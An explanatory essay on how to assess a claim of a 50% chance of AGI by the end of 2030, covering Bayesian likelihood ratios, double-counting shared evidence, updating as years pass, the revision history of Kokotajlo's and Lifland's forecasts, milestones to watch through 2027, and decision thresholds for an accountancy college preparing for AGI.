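Suppose someone claims a 50% chance that AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defines it, will exist by the end of 2030. In brief, the definition requires a company to be selling AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost.

FRI's panel could settle the claim by voting in 2031 on whether such a system was on sale by 31 December 2030. The claim is void if the leading developers stop training their best models for more than six months in total.

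### Choosing the inputs

The assessment needs four inputs. Every value in the table is illustrative, and readers should replace them with their own.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1.1% | 4.4% | 8% |
| Probability that known methods are enough (q) | 24% | 50% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of the trend | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Likelihood ratio of testimony | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |

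The starting probability is 1.1% if we count years of research and 4.4% if we count computation. The 8% figure is generous, because Davidson's formula produces it when we start counting in 2000 and assume AGI had a 1 in 21 chance of arriving in the first year, which is far above the range he preferred.

The trend's ratio covers the combined claim that known methods are enough and are improving as fast as the measurements show. A ratio of 25 raises the probability from 4.4% to 54%. The earlier assumption of a 60% chance within five years if known methods are enough gives a similar figure, 52% over four years.

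The range for the trend is wide because the people who measured it aren't sure what it means. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index behind this figure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both are reasons to use a lower ratio. However, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

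The ratio for testimony is 1 if experts know nothing relevant beyond the trend. The middle value suits a company head with a commercial reason to name an early date, and the high value suits somebody with inside knowledge and nothing to gain. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a good reason for setting the ratio a little above 1. If nobody at an AI company expected automated coding by 2029, that would be strong evidence against it, so it must be some evidence in favour that some researchers there expect it.

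### The resulting range

The trend and testimony count only if known methods are enough. If an idea is missing, rapid progress with current methods is little evidence of when somebody will find it, so the starting probability stands:

probability = q × (probability after trend and testimony) + (1 − q) × starting probability

The middle inputs start with a probability of 4.4%, or odds of 0.046. Multiplying by 25 and then by 1.3 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. Weighting that 60% and the starting 4.4% equally gives a result of 32%. The result is 2% with every input at its low value and 87% with every input at its high value.

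Few people would choose all the low values or all the high ones. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 14% | 41% |
| Probability that known methods are enough | 18% | 54% |
| Trend | 14% | 45% |
| Testimony | 29% | 41% |

The probability that known methods are enough affects the result most, and raising it is the only single change that takes the result past 50%. This ranking depends partly on the invented ranges. Regardless of those ranges, someone who starts from 4.4% and gives even odds that known methods are enough can't go above 52%, however strong the trend and the testimony are, because the probability stays at 4.4% if known methods aren't enough.

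With the other inputs at their middle values, a 50% forecast requires an 82% probability that known methods are enough. Of the 81 possible combinations of values in the first table, 15 reach 50%, and 14 of those set this probability at 90%. Anyone defending the claim therefore has to argue mainly that known methods are enough. Another chart of rising test scores would help their case only if it were relevant to that question.

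### Counting the same trend twice

The middle calculation uses the trend once, with a ratio of 25. Suppose the reader then notices that several respected forecasters have moved their dates earlier and multiplies by another 5, which raises the result from 32% to 46%. If those forecasters moved because they had read the same measurements, the reader has learned nothing new and should have stayed at 32%.

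To avoid this, ask what the expert would have said with only the evidence the reader already has:

ratio for the testimony = odds the expert gives ÷ odds the expert would give from the shared evidence alone

If an expert says 60% and would have said 50% from the public trend alone, the ratio is 1.5. If she would have said 60% anyway, the ratio is 1. Few experts publish the forecast they would have made from the trend alone, but an interviewer can ask for it.

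The links between forecasters can be long. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt cited METR's time horizons as part of the case for changing his forecast in 2026. In August, Kokotajlo needed to estimate how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the speed-up from AI was doubling about every 3.6 months, but he used five months, partly because Greenblatt and Lifland thought growth was slower, according to AI Futures Project. His forecast also uses METR's time horizons directly. Anyone who counts METR, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo as three sources is counting some of METR's evidence three times. (Here the deference made Kokotajlo's date later, so shared opinions don't always push forecasts in the same direction.)

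Forecasters sometimes can't trace what influenced them. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. Treating that revision as new evidence would be a mistake.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue, gave almost the same date for an automated coder. He described the answers as independent, but the same small team chose the inputs for all three, and its members acknowledge they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen results from a simple version of the speed-up model before he set his inputs for it. The agreement deserves some weight, though less than if three separate teams had reached it.

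### When a year passes without AGI

A forecast should change as time passes, even if nothing else happens. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a 50% chance within four years means:

yearly chance = 1 − 0.5^(1/4) = 15.9%

The next table shows what someone with this view should say at the end of each year if AGI still hasn't arrived.

| Time of forecast | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median date |
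|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 50% | End of 2030 |
| End of 2027 | 41% | End of 2031 |
| End of 2028 | 29% | End of 2032 |
| End of 2029 | 16% | End of 2033 |

The median moves a year later for every year that passes. A forecaster who says in 2026 that AGI is probably four years away, and says the same in 2028, is being consistent, though she may look evasive. She should also say that her probability of AGI by 2030 has fallen from 50% to 29%.

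The median can move much further for good reasons. Suppose another forecaster gives even odds that known methods are enough for AGI. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% a year if they are and 1% a year if they aren't. At the end of 2026, his median is 2035. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he should lower the probability that known methods are enough from 50% to 36%, because two years without AGI are more likely if an idea is missing, and his median moves to 2052.

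A journalist could fairly report that he had moved his date by 17 years, though his probability of AGI by the end of 2030 would have fallen only from 36% to 17%. Most of his probability is either in the next few years or spread thinly over the following century, so a modest change can move his median by many years. It is therefore better to compare a forecaster's old and new probabilities for a fixed year than the old and new medians.

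He would also be less sure of the date. A forecaster at AI Futures Project expected the team's uncertainty to shrink on average as data came in. But it might grow if the evidence pointed to later dates, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Signs of a bad forecaster

Repeated failure at high confidence should reduce trust in a forecaster, though a date that keeps moving back doesn't prove bad faith. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI within four years, then does so again when the four years are up. There is a 25% chance that AGI won't arrive in either period. If the forecaster instead gives a 90% chance within two years, three times in a row, all three forecasts should miss only once in a thousand. After three such misses, overconfidence is a far better explanation than bad luck.

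A forecaster can be overconfident and still honest. Evidence of bad faith would be a company head giving investors an early date and regulators a late one in the same month, or moving the date earlier before each fundraising attempt without offering new evidence. Quietly changing the definition of AGI as the deadline approaches and deleting the old forecast are also bad signs.

Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to check by also predicting what should happen along the way. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls it unfortunate that the prediction was imprecise and came without intermediate predictions. The essay tries to restate the prediction so that events could prove it false, and to describe what progress through 2027 would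 have to look like. Readers can do the same for any dated forecast, preferably before the results come in.

### How real forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published more of their past forecasts than most forecasters have. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row subtracts a year and a half because both men moved their dates earlier by that much in April 2026.

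| When they answered | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, the passage of time would explain only nine months of either shift. Lifland attributes most of his shift to corrections in the team's model and then to the results of a new model.

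Several newspapers made Kokotajlo's change look even bigger by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the median in the new one.

The dates then moved earlier. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance before 2028. So within 19 months, Lifland's median had moved several years later and then at least five years earlier.

The revisions appear to have been made in good faith. The dates moved in both directions, and the team published its reasons and kept its old numbers available. The delay announced around the end of 2025 also made the scenario Kokotajlo was famous for look less likely. But the size of the swings shows how sensitive these medians are to a new model or a single report, so someone planning for the next decade shouldn't rebuild the plan around each new median.

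The wider field moved in a similar way. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster, says forecasts became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then longer than before in the second half of the year. He asks whether mood, confusion or genuinely unpredictable research results caused the swing. Going by Kokotajlo's account, shared influences seem to have been partly responsible. He says he moved his median to 2028 in February 2025 because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague, though events had probably made him receptive to it.

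A forecaster can limit the effect of mood by deciding in advance how to revise the forecast. Kokotajlo compares events with the detailed schedule in *AI 2027* and stretches the rest of the schedule to match. In August 2026 he estimated that events were moving at 75% of the scheduled pace, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would have implied early 2028. This rule prevents one impressive demonstration from moving the date by five years, though it can't show that the schedule was right.

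According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, fell from 50 years to five in four years. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the expected wait stays constant, so the passing of time can't explain the drop. Under that assumption, a 50-year average wait implies about an 8% chance of AGI within four years, and a five-year wait implies 59%. Moving from 8% to 59% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 17.

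Since then the date has mostly moved later. In 2025, Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system was in 2031, and in July 2026 its list of questions gave October 2032. The date moved later by roughly as much time as had passed, as it would if forecasters had learned nothing on balance about how fast AI would arrive. This is surprising because AI's test scores had exceeded most forecasts that year. Perhaps some participants hadn't updated their old predictions.

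These dates aren't direct evidence about the claim for 2030. 80,000 Hours warns of problems with Metaculus's definition, and Sarma and colleagues note that it includes a robotics requirement, which FRI's definition lacks. The July median also came before METR's report on Anthropic.

### Results to look for by the end of 2027

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 and nothing else has changed, the middle estimate for the claim will fall from 32% to 25%, assuming the chance of arrival is the same each year. Other results should move the estimate up or down from there. To decide how much, a reader has to estimate how likely each result is if AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and how likely the same result is if AGI won't arrive in that period.

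In their pilot survey, METR and FRI similarly asked how likely progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

The probabilities in the next table are again illustrative.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Chance if the claim will come true | Chance if it won't | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
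| AI completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time | 70% | 35% | 40% | 13% |
| Judges who don't know the source rate AI's research plans and reports as highly as professionals' | 50% | 15% | 53% | 16% |
| A system on sale builds lasting skill in a new job from a few weeks of practice | 40% | 10% | 57% | 18% |
| Outsiders at a second company, with evidence they can publish, find that AI has doubled the speed of progress | 45% | 15% | 50% | 18% |
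| The time horizon takes more than a year to double | 10% | 40% | 8% | 33% |

AI completing longer software tasks would have a fairly weak effect because a reader who trusts the trend already expects it. An AI product that gained lasting skill from practice would have the strongest effect. Many sceptics think this requires an idea that nobody has had, so they would lose one of their main reasons for a low q.

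If seeing a result would raise the estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate. Someone who would treat AI completing month-long software tasks as strong evidence for AGI by 2030 must treat its failure to do so as at least some evidence against it. People often break this rule without noticing because they decide what a result means only after seeing it.

The rows can't simply be combined. A single advance could easily cause all of the first four results, and multiplying their ratios would then count it four times, raising the estimate from 25% to 96%. A cautious reader could use the full ratio for the strongest result and a much smaller one for each of the others.

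How much a reader should revise a forecast also depends on what they expected. FRI's experts gave a median date of 2030 for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. If that happens in 2027, most of them will have to change their forecasts more than someone who had extended METR's trend.

### Belief and action

How much evidence a forecast needs also depends on what someone will do with it. Suppose a college that trains accountants thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. For £200,000, it can rewrite its courses and contracts to let staff and students move to other subjects, which would save £10 million if AGI arrived by then. The expected saving is 10% of £10 million, or £1 million. That is five times the cost, so the preparation is worthwhile.

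The college could instead close its accountancy school. Closure would cost £30 million and be irreversible, because the staff would leave and the college would sell the building. Suppose it would save £100 million if AGI arrived. At the same 10% probability as before, the expected saving is £10 million, a third of the cost, so the college should keep the school open.

The new courses are worthwhile at any probability above 2%, while closing the school is worthwhile only above 30%. We can use these thresholds in place of the claimed probability to calculate how much evidence each decision needs. Somebody who starts at 4.4% needs no further evidence to justify the new courses. Closing the school requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9, and believing that AGI is as likely as not by the end of 2030 requires a ratio of about 22. A critic who correctly judges the evidence for the 50%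 forecast to be inadequate can therefore still be wrong to oppose cheap preparation.

An irreversible step should usually meet a higher standard than its break-even probability, because waiting may bring better evidence. If the college put the chance of AGI at 32%, closing now would have an expected gain of £2 million. Suppose that waiting a year would cut the possible saving to £90 million, and that by then there is a 40% chance the estimate will have risen to 56% and a 60% chance it will have fallen to 16%. If the estimate rises, closing has an expected gain of £20.4 million. If it falls, the college keeps its school and loses nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of about £8.2 million, roughly four times that of closing immediately.

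Waiting works only if the college decides beforehand what would change its mind. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set such triggers in advance and tie them to observable events. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also point out that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, which would leave little time for slow preparations. Training inspectors or passing a law can take that long, so a government that wants either in place by 2030 may have to begin before any trigger is met.
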